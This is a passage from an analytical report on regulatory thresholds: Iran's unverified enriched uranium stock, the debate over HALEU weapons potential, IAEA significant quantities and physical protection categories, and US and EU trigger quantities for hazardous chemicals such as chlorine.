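| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 | 67% | 46% |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 | 2% | 6% |
| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 | 5% | 41% |

The most enriched band made up a twentieth of the weight but about two-fifths of the uranium-235, which a limit on total weight would barely reflect. The deal's stock limit worked only because the deal also capped the enrichment level. Once Iran had dropped that cap, total weight was a poor measure of the danger. In the IAEA's last reporting period before the attacks, the 60 percent band grew by 32.3 kilograms while the 20 percent band shrank by 90.4 kilograms, as one would expect if Iran was using the 20 percent material to make more at 60 percent. The IAEA notes that Iran is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to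 have produced highly enriched uranium.

### A limit of zero and an unknown stock

The attacks lasted from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the UN Security Council voted on whether to restore the sanctions it had suspended under the 2015 agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*, their return "effectively ends" the agreement.

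The older Security Council resolutions, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment, returned along with the sanctions, so Iran's legal limit is now zero rather than 3.67 percent. But nobody can check whether Iran is complying. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA's June report, shows that the agency no longer knows the stock's size, enrichment level or location. The report repeats the figures for 13 June 2025 because the agency has nothing newer. An inspection agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 lasted until 20 November, when Iran declared it terminated. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA inspected only the Bushehr power station during the period the report covers.

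On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, opposed the decision. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. As of mid-November 2026 they had still not seen the plant and did not know exactly where it was. On 19 November Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the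 United States, Britain, France and Germany were again demanding access and warning that Iran's enriched uranium stock remained unverified.

The old deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium, and inspectors could report how much it had to within a fraction of a kilogram. The present resolutions ban enrichment, but inspectors have no current figure for Iran's uranium. Judging by these two periods, inspectors' access did more to keep other governments informed than the strictness of the enrichment limit did.

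In February 2026, as part of a proposal for a new agreement, Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years, then enrich on a scale tied to the needs of planned research reactors, without building up a stock of enriched gas. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* bases that account on officials' descriptions, since the association had not seen the document, and suggests that the reactor plan was probably too ambitious. Tying enrichment to need makes the limit depend on the country's own forecast of how many reactors it will build.

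In June 2026 the United States and Iran reached an interim deal to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that it required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium. Dilution mixes it with less enriched uranium, so Iran would have to repeat separative work to re-enrich it. The deal left the rest of the nuclear programme to two months of further talks, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026). By late October mediators were working on another draft, described in Reuters' *Qatari mediators present Iran with new deal to end the war* (2026).

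Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) relayed a claim by the broadcaster Al Arabiya that a Qatari and Pakistani initiative would again limit Iran's enrichment to 3.67 percent. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and Al Arabiya's sources were unnamed, so the claim is unconfirmed. A return to 3.67 percent would not be surprising, though, because negotiators have already agreed on that figure once and could avoid arguing over a new one. A cap on new production would not address the uranium that Iran has already enriched to 60 percent.

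### The dispute over HALEU

Iran's 60 percent uranium is far above the 20 percent line, but there is a separate argument about fuel just below it. *High-assay low-enriched uranium* (HALEU) is uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. Many proposed small reactors would use it, often at just under 20 percent. To help create a supply, the US government allocated $2.7 billion in 2024 to subsidise the production of enriched uranium, including HALEU. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says the Energy Department is also covering half the cost of two demonstration plants that would each use several tonnes of HALEU. One is the Natrium reactor that TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, plans to build in Wyoming.

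In June 2024 the journal *Science* published "The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium", by Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel. As IPFM summarises it, they argued that a practical weapon is possible with uranium above about 12 percent, and that the plans for HALEU had not carefully considered the risks of proliferation and terrorism. They wanted the US weapons laboratories to assess the question. They also wanted independent experts to review the result, because the Energy Department, which oversees the laboratories, promotes the fuel. (Neither summary of the case comes from a neutral party. Von Hippel co-founded the panel, and Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists.)

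In *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Cosgrove and Read (2024) interpret the *Science* article by Kemp and his co-authors as a call for a civilian enrichment limit of 10 or 12 percent. They found its case for the danger unconvincing in several respects. They also argue that a maximum enrichment level should be set by weighing risks against benefits, and that the article almost completely dismissed the drawbacks of a lower limit for nuclear technology. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, was similarly "unconvinced" that HALEU could lead to a surge in proliferation. Its open letter to the journal, reported in ExchangeMonitor's *ANS blasts Science over weaponizable HALEU story* (2024), also criticised the implied recommendation that the United States should act unilaterally.

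The government's response was more open. On 2 January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, said the agency was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies. She named reactor type, enrichment level, quantity and form of fuel as important factors in the risk. Her term ended with the change of administration that month. IPFM was unsure whether her successor would be as interested, but expected the study to go ahead.

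Outsiders cannot settle how practical a HALEU weapon would be because the best evidence is classified. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* reports that, in publicly available studies, US national laboratories call the direct use of HALEU in weapons impractical but not impossible. Hafstad wrote much the same in 1954 about uranium at 20 percent. He wanted to limit the quantity, and a plant with three tonnes of such fuel would hold nearly a hundred times what he would have allowed an entire country. Yet under both US and international rules, no amount of HALEU requires the highest category of physical protection, so the rules now treat fuel at 19.75 percent much as Hafstad treated fuel at 10 percent.

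Cosgrove and Read are right that a lower enrichment limit would have drawbacks, and the *Science* paper should have discussed them more fully. But regulators could instead keep the limit at 20 percent and add a weight limit, or require stronger protection as the quantity grows. Either change would spare a research reactor that uses a few kilograms and place the burden on plants that hold tonnes.

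HALEU also gives a head start to any country with its own enrichment plant, because enriching uranium to just under 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A limit of 10 or 12 percent would not reduce that head start much, since most of the work is done before uranium reaches 5 percent. The case for a lower limit therefore depends mainly on whether someone could use the fuel directly in a weapon, which only the weapons laboratories can judge.

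## Significant quantities and graded protection of nuclear material

The 20 percent line classifies uranium by enrichment, regardless of quantity. Two other systems in nuclear law also take quantity into account. The IAEA plans its inspections around a *significant quantity* to detect governments secretly taking material from their own civilian plants. Operators must also guard their material against theft, and three protection categories determine how heavily. Both systems cover the same plutonium and uranium, but the amount treated as serious is four or five times larger for inspections than for protection against theft.

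### The official values

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The amount allows for losses in conversion and manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium.

Because the agency counts only the uranium-235, the total weight of uranium in a significant quantity depends on the enrichment. At 20 percent it is 125 kilograms. At 19.75 percent, the standard for converted research reactors, it is about 380 kilograms, so lowering enrichment by a quarter of a percentage point triples the amount. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

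The agency pairs each amount with a *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components if it had already built the facilities, tested the processes and made all the other parts. The detection goals in the table come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, which says they should roughly match the conversion times.

| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
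|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU, not irradiated | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| LEU | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The one-month detection goal suits fresh metal poorly, since a month is three or four times the estimated conversion time. Some critics go further and argue that detection is useful only if it leaves time to stop the weapon. Governments would probably need weeks or months to agree on a response, so even instant detection would come too late for plutonium metal. No detection goal can solve this problem while states are legally allowed to hold such material.

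The agency may also accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The significant quantity stays the same, but inspectors can visit less often. The agency reached that conclusion for 75 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

### A target for inspectors

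The significant quantity mainly determines how intensively inspectors check a country's nuclear material. It does not limit possession, so a country can hold hundreds of significant quantities without breaking any rule, provided it declares them and lets inspectors check.

At each facility, the IAEA wants to be able to conclude that nobody has diverted one significant quantity or more since the last full stocktaking. It distinguishes between a state taking the whole amount at once (*abrupt* diversion) and taking a little at a time (*protracted* diversion). Frequent visits help against abrupt diversion, and careful accounts help against protracted diversion. If the records and the material differ by one significant quantity or more, the agency investigates the discrepancy as a possible anomaly.

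The safeguards agreements do set a threshold below which material can be exempted from inspection, but it is much lower. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and HEU in total.

Since the inspection goals applied to one facility at a time, a state could in theory keep slightly less than a significant quantity at each of several sites and divert some from each. In 1993 the IAEA said it also aimed to detect cumulative diversion across a whole country. It raised inspections from one to four a year at sites holding less than one significant quantity of plutonium or HEU, if the state's total at such sites exceeded half a significant quantity.

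### Provisional numbers that stayed

The IAEA has no weapons expertise of its own, so it based the values on information that the nuclear-armed states supplied in the mid-1960s. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) traces the figures to a 1967 United Nations document. The IAEA's standing advisory group on safeguards later recommended them as estimates for a country's first weapon. The group described its 1977 estimates as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

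The provisional figures are still in use. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes the physicist Edwin Lyman, who found the same 25 and 75 kilograms for uranium in the agency's first glossary, from 1980. In 1990 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked the nuclear-armed states whether the agency should revise the definitions, but none replied. The IAEA could not easily pick a better number itself, because the countries with the evidence kept it secret.

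### When measurement cannot reach the threshold

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and separates the plutonium from it. If a large plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, or a thousand significant quantities, a 1 percent error in its accounts amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The accounts could therefore show several weapons' worth of plutonium missing even if none had been diverted.

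If the 80 kilograms is treated as the standard deviation of the error, the IAEA would have to ignore any apparent shortage below about 132 kilograms to keep the probability of a false alarm at or below 5 percent, as it normally does. At that threshold, removing exactly one significant quantity would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, hardly more often than if nothing had been taken. For a 90 percent chance of detection, which the agency classes as high, about 234 kilograms would have to be missing. Lowering the threshold to 8 kilograms would not help much, because the alarm would then go off in 46 percent of years at a plant that had lost nothing.

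The problem grows with the size of the plant because the error is a percentage and the threshold is a fixed weight. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, about as much as the plant in the example. Its older Tokai plant had a capacity of 90 tonnes. In the same proportions, Tokai would handle about 900 kilograms of plutonium a year with an error of 9 kilograms, close to one significant quantity.

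Until about 1990 the IAEA judged reprocessing plants by a looser target, sometimes several significant quantities, which reflected what instruments could then detect. It dropped that target as measurements improved, but in the mid-1990s accounting alone still could not show that a large plant had lost less than one significant quantity in a year. The plant in the example would have to cut its error from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent to give inspectors a 90 percent chance of detecting an 8-kilogram loss.

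Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas, which lets them confirm that nobody has moved or opened an item since they last measured it. The IAEA calls this *containment and surveillance*. It works well for whole fuel assemblies and cans of finished plutonium, but less well in the middle of the plant, where the plutonium is in solution and moves through pipes behind heavy shielding.

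They can also draw up the accounts more often. The example plant handles about 667 kilograms a month, and 1 percent of that is 6.7 kilograms. With monthly accounts, the chance of detecting an abrupt loss of 8 kilograms rises from 6 percent to about a third, although twelve tests a year produce more false alarms than one.

Monthly accounts are less effective against protracted diversion. If the errors are independent from month to month, they partly cancel out and the uncertainty for the year is about 23 kilograms. But if a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month, the errors add up to 80 kilograms again. Both figures are too low, because they leave out the error in measuring the material still in the pipes and tanks each month. Some plants track flows and stocks daily or weekly, which gives statisticians far more data for detecting a pattern of small losses.

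### Whether the values are too high

Cochran and Paine, writing for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argue that the IAEA's significant quantities are too high even for a country's first weapon. If so, a state could take enough material for a weapon without reaching the amount that inspectors plan to detect. The US Energy Department's practice gives their argument some support. Moore reports that the department uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

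Part of the gap arises because the IAEA's figures allow for process losses. This is a weak defence, though, since a state could recover much of the lost material.

Cost is a better argument against lowering the significant quantity. Moore estimates that halving the value for plutonium would require the IAEA, which is chronically short of money, to inspect about twice as often. That estimate is probably too simple, because at sites that already hold more than one significant quantity, a lower value would mostly mean more samples and measurements on each visit. Visits would become more frequent mainly at small sites whose holdings exceeded one significant quantity only under the new value. Either way the agency would pay more, and it would gain little at a large reprocessing plant. A measurement uncertainty of eighty kilograms is ten significant quantities now and would be twenty at half the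 value, but the measurements would be no more precise.

Moore also objects that many writers call the significant quantity the minimum needed for a weapon. It is a planning figure, and inspectors can detect smaller losses, though with lower probability. But he accepts that if a state could divert enough material for a weapon while staying below the threshold, the system arguably has a "hole". He wants governments to acknowledge it and to adjust the values if the risk becomes too great.

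The critics are probably right that significant quantities are set too high, but lower ones probably would not have prevented much. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran its weapons programme mainly at undeclared sites, which no inspector visited. It illicitly made a few grams of plutonium at a declared reactor, far below any threshold that inspectors could use. The IAEA was also struggling to meet its existing goals. In 1993 it fully met its detection-time goal at only 63 percent of the facilities that held plutonium or HEU. Extra money would probably have done more good if spent on meeting those goals than on enforcing a lower threshold.

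### Three categories of protection

The IAEA inspects nuclear material, but governments are responsible for guarding it. Two texts set out what governments should require. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is a treaty that opened for signature in March 1980 and at first dealt mainly with international transport. INFCIRC/225 is a more detailed set of IAEA recommendations. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series*, from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT), explains that the recommendations have always covered material within a country as well, and that an amendment extends the Convention's duties to such material.

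Both texts sort material with the same table, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reproduces in its export rules as *Appendix M to Part 110*. The main rows for material that has not been in a reactor are below, with uranium again measured by its uranium-235 content.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Under 2 kg, over 500 g | 500 g or less, over 15 g |
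| Uranium at 20 percent or more | 5 kg or more | Under 5 kg, over 1 kg | 1 kg or less, over 15 g |
| Uranium from 10 to under 20 percent | None | 10 kg or more | Under 10 kg, over 1 kg |
| Enriched uranium below 10 percent | None | None | 10 kg or more |

Category I begins at a quarter of a significant quantity of plutonium and a fifth of one of HEU. These lower thresholds make sense for guarding because a thief might take part of a significant quantity from each of several places. Low thresholds are also easier to apply to guarding than to inspection, because fences and guards work without anyone having to detect a small loss in a large flow, as inspectors must.

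Each category from III up to I adds duties to those of the category below it. The NRC reprints the Convention's requirements for material in storage during an international shipment in *Appendix E to Part 73*. Category III material must be stored in an area with controlled access. For Category II, the area must also have a physical barrier with few entrances and be watched constantly by guards or electronic devices. For Category I, everyone who may enter must also be checked for trustworthiness, and the guards must be in close communication with forces that can respond to an attack.

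Transport rules follow the same pattern. The treaty text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), East Germany's official gazette, requires special precautions for Categories II and III. For Category I, escorts must also watch the shipment constantly and stay in contact with response forces. For more than 500 kilograms of natural uranium, the parties need only give advance notice and confirm that the shipment arrived.

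Graded duties make each threshold less important. An operator whose plutonium rises from 1.9 to 2.1 kilograms has to vet staff and arrange for a response force, but already has the barrier and the surveillance. If all the duties began at 2 kilograms, the operator would have a much stronger reason to stay at 1.9. Amounts below the lowest threshold in the table still call for "prudent management practice", a vague standard that resembles the general duty in US chemical law.

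### Radiation, form and split stocks

Used fuel can be so radioactive that a thief would struggle to carry it away. Fuel that was in Category I or II when fresh may therefore drop one category while its radiation exceeds one gray per hour at one metre without shielding. A person at that distance could receive a fatal dose within several hours. The radiation fades with time, so fuel stored for decades can return to its original category.

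By contrast, ordinary power-reactor fuel can move to a stricter category after use. Fresh fuel below 10 percent enrichment never rises above Category III, but used fuel, which contains plutonium, belongs in Category II for international transport. A government may choose a different category for used fuel that remains in the country.

The table does not account for chemical form. A kilogram of plutonium falls in the same category whether it is metal or in a compound, even though the IAEA's conversion times are shorter for metal. The table also does not distinguish between moderate and very large amounts of HALEU. Category II includes both ten kilograms of uranium-235 at 19.75 percent enrichment and the nearly 600 kilograms in three tonnes of such fuel.

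An operator might try to reach a lower category by dividing a stock. Three kilograms of plutonium is in Category I, but two buildings with 1.5 kilograms each would be in Category II if the regulator looked at them separately. INFCIRC/225 lets an operator protect parts of a site at different levels, with the regulator's agreement. It also provides for adding together the material in several buildings to decide how to protect the group. (US accident rules for chemicals, by contrast, count each process separately.)

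A stock can also fall below the Category I threshold because it is split between materials. A site with 1.5 kilograms of plutonium and 3 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU is below Category I on both rows of the table. US rules address this with a formula that adds the grams of uranium-235 in HEU to 2.5 times the grams of plutonium. The multiplier is the ratio between the table's 5-kilogram and 2-kilogram thresholds. A total of 5,000 or more is a "formula quantity", which the NRC equates with Category I. This site's total is 3,000 plus 3,750, or 6,750, so it needs the strictest protection.

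Governments have found the table hard to revise. The IAEA noted in the second revision of INFCIRC/225, in 1989, that a number of member states wanted the categories reviewed as soon as possible. The fifth revision, from 2011, still has the 2-kilogram and 5-kilogram thresholds of the 1980 Convention. The agency can change its recommendations fairly easily, but DFAT describes them as evolving in step with the Convention, and the third revision was partly meant to align them with it. Changing the numbers only in the recommendations would leave governments with two conflicting tables, and changing them in the Convention requires its parties to agree.

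## Trigger quantities for hazardous chemicals

US chemical law contains hundreds of thresholds, while the nuclear thresholds are few. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets many of the chemical thresholds with a published formula that outsiders can check, whereas much of the evidence behind the nuclear ones is secret. A single chemical can have several thresholds because different laws attach different duties to it.

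### A default of one pound

The 1980 Superfund law deals mainly with cleaning up hazardous waste, but it also requires the person in charge of a facility or ship to call a federal hotline as soon as they learn that it has released at least the *reportable quantity* of a hazardous substance in a 24-hour period. Congress set this quantity at one pound for every substance that did not already have a figure under the Clean Water Act, and let EPA change it. By 1986 the list of hazardous substances had 717 entries.

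The one-pound default is far too strict for most chemicals. EPA's *Reportable Quantity (RQ) Adjustment Methodology* describes such figures as provisional and says they often do not reflect how hazardous a substance is. A strict default has the advantage that delay burdens industry more than the public, so companies that want a higher threshold have a reason to submit data. In 1986, for example, EPA kept lead at one pound while it studied whether lead causes cancer.

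EPA's adjusted figures are 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 pounds, levels it took from its Clean Water Act rules. According to the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality's *Oregon Environmental Quality Commission Meeting Materials* (1987), one pound stood for the small containers normally used in commerce and 5,000 pounds for bulk shipments. Packaging therefore set the ends of the scale, and toxicology determines only where a chemical falls between them.

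### The formula

EPA first scores each substance on the agency's *primary criteria*: toxicity to mammals and to aquatic life, ignitability, reactivity, long-term (chronic) toxicity, and potential to cause cancer. *Five Components of the Reportable Quantity (RQ) Adjustment Methodology* gives the scales, four of which are below. Lethal doses are in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and lethal concentrations are in milligrams per litre of water.

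| Reportable quantity | Oral dose that kills half the test mammals | Concentration that kills half the test fish | Chronic toxicity score | Cancer hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lb | Under 0.1 | Under 0.1 | 81–100 | High |
| 10 lb | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 41–80 | Medium |
| 100 lb | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 21–40 | Low |
| 1,000 lb | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 | 6–20 | None |
| 5,000 lb | 100 to 500 | 100 to 500 | 1–5 | None |

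EPA sets a tentative trigger quantity under each criterion and adopts the lowest. When a company asked EPA to raise the quantity for chloroethane from 100 to 5,000 pounds, arguing that it was the least toxic chemical of its type, EPA agreed about the toxicity but kept the quantity at 100 pounds because chloroethane catches fire easily.

EPA then considers how fast bacteria, water or sunlight break the substance down. If it quickly turns into something less hazardous, EPA usually raises the trigger quantity by one level. If it turns into something more hazardous, EPA gives it the trigger quantity of that more hazardous substance.

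EPA's *Reportable Quantity Adjustments* (1995) applied these steps to ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of antifreeze. Its reportable quantity started at the statutory one pound. The lethal doses in the animal studies were all above 499 milligrams per kilogram, which gave a tentative figure of 5,000 pounds. Chronic toxicity gave 1,000 pounds, the lower of the two, which became the primary figure. Because bacteria break ethylene glycol down readily, EPA raised that figure one level, to 5,000 pounds.

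The formula still leaves room for judgement. The chronic toxicity score is the product of two ratings from 1 to 10, one for dose and one for the severity of the effect. For diethanolamine, an industrial chemical, EPA and its critics generally agreed on a dose rating of 3.8 but disagreed about the severity of kidney damage in a 13-week animal study. EPA rated the damage 7, which gave a score of 26.6 and a trigger quantity of 100 pounds. The critics' rating of 5 would have given a score of 19 and a trigger quantity of 1,000 pounds. They also wanted the quantity raised further to 5,000 pounds, 50 times EPA's figure, because the chemical biodegrades, but EPA found that the supporting tests had used sewage bacteria already adapted to it.

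Outsiders can also persuade EPA to change a figure. EPA had proposed 100 pounds for m-xylene, a solvent, but raised it to 1,000 after companies submitted new tests on fathead minnows. Its close relative p-xylene stayed at 100 after the same kind of test. The method can tighten the rules as well as loosen them. In the 1986 round, EPA raised the figures for 31 individual substances, lowered them for 30 and left 34 unchanged. A later revision in the Federal Register (1994) cut lead acetate from 5,000 pounds to 10.

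### A trigger for a phone call

EPA chose not to model what a spill of each chemical would do in realistic conditions because it considered that approach too complex for the purpose. In the Federal Register (1986) it called the reportable quantity "a trigger for notification" and said the number does not separate hazardous releases from harmless ones. Officials assess every report and may decide to do nothing. A company is liable for cleaning up a release even if it was too small to report.

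Some companies nevertheless treated the federal trigger quantity as a safety limit. Oregon's staff knew of firms that believed EPA had found smaller spills harmless and that they could therefore leave them in place. Partly for this reason, Oregon set its own quantities in September 1986 at a tenth of the federal ones, except where the federal quantity was already one pound. Industry objected that two sets of numbers would confuse truck drivers and production workers.

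Over the next six months Oregon recorded 222 spills, only six of which fell between its own threshold and the federal one, and the state went back to the federal thresholds. Six is probably an undercount, because the state didn't hear about every spill and in 49 cases nobody knew the quantity at the time. But about two-thirds of the spills were reported by someone other than the responsible party, and lowering a threshold has little effect if the people who cause spills don't report them.

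### Five lines for chlorine

Chlorine, which many waterworks use as a disinfectant, shows how far the thresholds for one substance can differ.

| Trigger | Chlorine | What counts | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable quantity | 10 lb | Amount released in 24 hours | Notify authorities |
| Emergency planning quantity | 100 lb | Amount on site | Take part in local emergency planning |
| Worker-safety threshold | 1,500 lb | Amount in one process | Run a process safety programme |
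| Accident-prevention threshold quantity | 2,500 lb | Amount in one process | Run a prevention programme and file a risk plan |
| Toxics Release Inventory | 10,000 or 25,000 lb | Amount used, or made or processed, in a year | Report releases and waste annually |

It makes sense for the release figure to be the lowest, since ten pounds of chlorine is already an emergency in the air but only a possible one in a cylinder. The planning quantities come from a separate method, which combines toxicity with how easily a substance spreads through the air. The two methods can give inconsistent results. J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 355* (2022) lists acrylamide at 5,000 pounds for release but at 1,000 for planning in its more easily dispersed forms. A plant could therefore have to plan for an accident it would not have to report under the release threshold. In 1989 EPA proposed adding the planning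 method to the release formula, which might have removed such mismatches, but it still describes that change as unfinished.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets the worker-safety threshold. A standard "ton container" of chlorine holds 2,000 pounds, so a site with one container is above OSHA's threshold but below EPA's, and EPA confirms that its programme does not cover such a site. OSHA protects workers, who may be standing beside the container, while EPA is mainly concerned with the public outside the site. That could reasonably explain OSHA's lower threshold for chlorine, though both agencies use 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia.

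### Annual totals and the release inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database, in 1986, two years after the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India. A covered facility generally has to report if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. Because these thresholds apply to a year's total, a plant can exceed them without ever having much of the chemical on site at once.

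Those amounts are too high for substances such as mercury, because even small releases persist in the environment and build up in living things over the years. EPA lowered the thresholds for many of these chemicals in 1999 under its power to revise them, which its *Superfund program* notice cites. The thresholds are now 100 pounds for some and 10 pounds for the most persistent. For dioxins the threshold is 0.1 grams, about 45 million times lower than the ordinary 10,000 pounds.

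In 2019, Congress set a 100-pound reporting threshold for many PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals" found in firefighting foam and non-stick coatings. At first, companies didn't have to count PFAS that made up only a small share of a mixture, so a company could use well over 100 pounds in dilute products without reporting. EPA ended this exemption in 2023 and left the 100-pound threshold unchanged.

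An earlier change loosened the reporting rules. Companies with small amounts of waste may file a short form, which names the chemical but leaves out the quantities released. In December 2006 EPA raised the limit for using this form from 500 pounds of waste a year to 5,000, provided that no more than 2,000 pounds of that entered the environment. It also allowed the short form for some persistent chemicals. EPA wanted to cut paperwork, but the public lost detail about smaller sources. Congress restored the old rules in March 2009. The 10,000-pound and 25,000-pound thresholds stayed the same throughout, so anyone tracking only those numbers would have missed both changes.

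### What to add together

EPA's accident-prevention programme counts the quantity in each process separately. Vessels belong to the same process if pipes connect them, or if they are close enough together that one accident could involve them both. Two one-ton containers of chlorine in the same room therefore count as 4,000 pounds, well above EPA's threshold. If they are in separate buildings, far enough apart that an accident at one could not reach the other, they count as two processes of 2,000 pounds each, and the programme covers neither. The rule reflects the danger fairly well because it adds up what a single accident could release.

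Whether a facility is covered depends on the peak amount of a chemical in a process, not the average. EPA's *What if the quantity in the process fluctuates?* says a facility must comply as soon as it exceeds the threshold, and suggests that a facility expecting to exceed it should consider filing early. Under EPA's *Updating RMP if substance no longer held in excess of threshold quantity*, a facility whose only covered process falls back below the threshold is no longer subject to the programme and has six months to deregister.

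The US programme compares the quantity of each toxic chemical with its threshold and does not add different chemicals together. A site with 2,000 pounds of chlorine and 9,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia is at 80 percent of the chlorine threshold and 90 percent of the ammonia threshold, so the programme does not cover it.

The European Union's Seveso III Directive, named after an Italian town contaminated by a chemical accident in 1976, does add them. The operator divides the amount of each substance on the whole site by that substance's threshold and adds the fractions. If the sum is 1 or more, the directive applies. Chlorine has a lower threshold of 10 tonnes and anhydrous ammonia one of 50 tonnes, so for a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia:

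6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

The site is covered, although neither chemical reaches its own threshold. Stricter duties begin at 25 tonnes for chlorine and 200 for ammonia. The sum for those thresholds is 0.24 + 0.125 = 0.365, which is below 1, so the site has only the basic duties. Operators do separate sums for toxic, fire and environmental hazards so that they don't add a poison to a fuel as if both posed the same danger. The US formula for combining plutonium and highly enriched uranium also weights the quantity of each material before adding them.

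Europe has a stricter aggregation rule than the US but higher thresholds. Its 10-tonne threshold for chlorine is almost nine times EPA's, and the site in the example would be in the US programme for its chlorine alone. Comparing only the thresholds, or only the aggregation rules, would give the wrong impression of which system covers more.

US rules for reporting spills of mixtures also treat each ingredient separately instead of adding fractions. A company that knows a mixture's proportions has to report a spill only if at least one ingredient reaches its own reportable quantity. A spill of 900 pounds of m-xylene and 90 pounds of p-xylene falls just short of both thresholds, so the company does not have to report it. If the company does not know the proportions, it must report any spill of at least 100 pounds of mixed xylenes, which gives it a reason to find them out.

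### Chemicals missing from the list

A formula can set a threshold quantity only for a listed substance. On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off an explosion of ammonium nitrate that killed 15 people and injured more than 260. The depot was already in EPA's accident-prevention programme because of its ammonia. Ammonium nitrate was on neither that programme's list nor OSHA's process safety list, so no quantity of it would have brought the depot into either programme.

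Officials did have a record of the ammonium nitrate, because the depot had reported it under a separate law on chemical inventories. That law covers far more chemicals. It identifies many of them by broad criteria rather than by name, according to a compliance manual from Florida's State Emergency Response Commission (SERC, 2018). But it only required the depot to report the stock, not to store it more safely.

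The explosion led to a presidential order on chemical safety and, in 2017, to new accident-prevention rules. The rules added duties for facilities already in the programme but did not add ammonium nitrate to the list. EPA left it off again when it revised the rules in 2024.

A similar gap appeared in May 2026, when a tank of methyl methacrylate, used to make plastics, threatened to explode at an aerospace plant in Garden Grove, California. About 50,000 residents and more than 20 schools had to evacuate, according to the LA School Report commentary *Gutting EPA Rules on Toxic Chemicals Puts Millions of Schoolkids at Risk* (2026). The tank cracked just enough to relieve the pressure. Methyl methacrylate has a reportable quantity and is in the release inventory, but it is not on EPA's accident-prevention list. CalMatters' *The chemical that caused the Garden Grove evacuations is stored all over*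 (2026) found 14 Californian facilities that had stored it in 2024, four of them in similar or larger amounts. California responded in September with a law that tightens building rules for sites storing explosive chemicals, according to CalMatters' *New law tightens rules on explosive chemicals after Garden Grove scare* (2026).

### The general duty clause

Congress anticipated that lists would have gaps, so the general duty clause covers extremely hazardous substances that EPA has not listed and small amounts of those it has listed. Owners must identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences if a release happens. The clause does not require them to file a plan or ask for approval.

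The clause does not define a safe facility in detail, so EPA looks to industry codes and to what similar companies do. The duty can therefore change with industry practice without a new rule, but as with flexible standards generally, companies are less certain what it requires.

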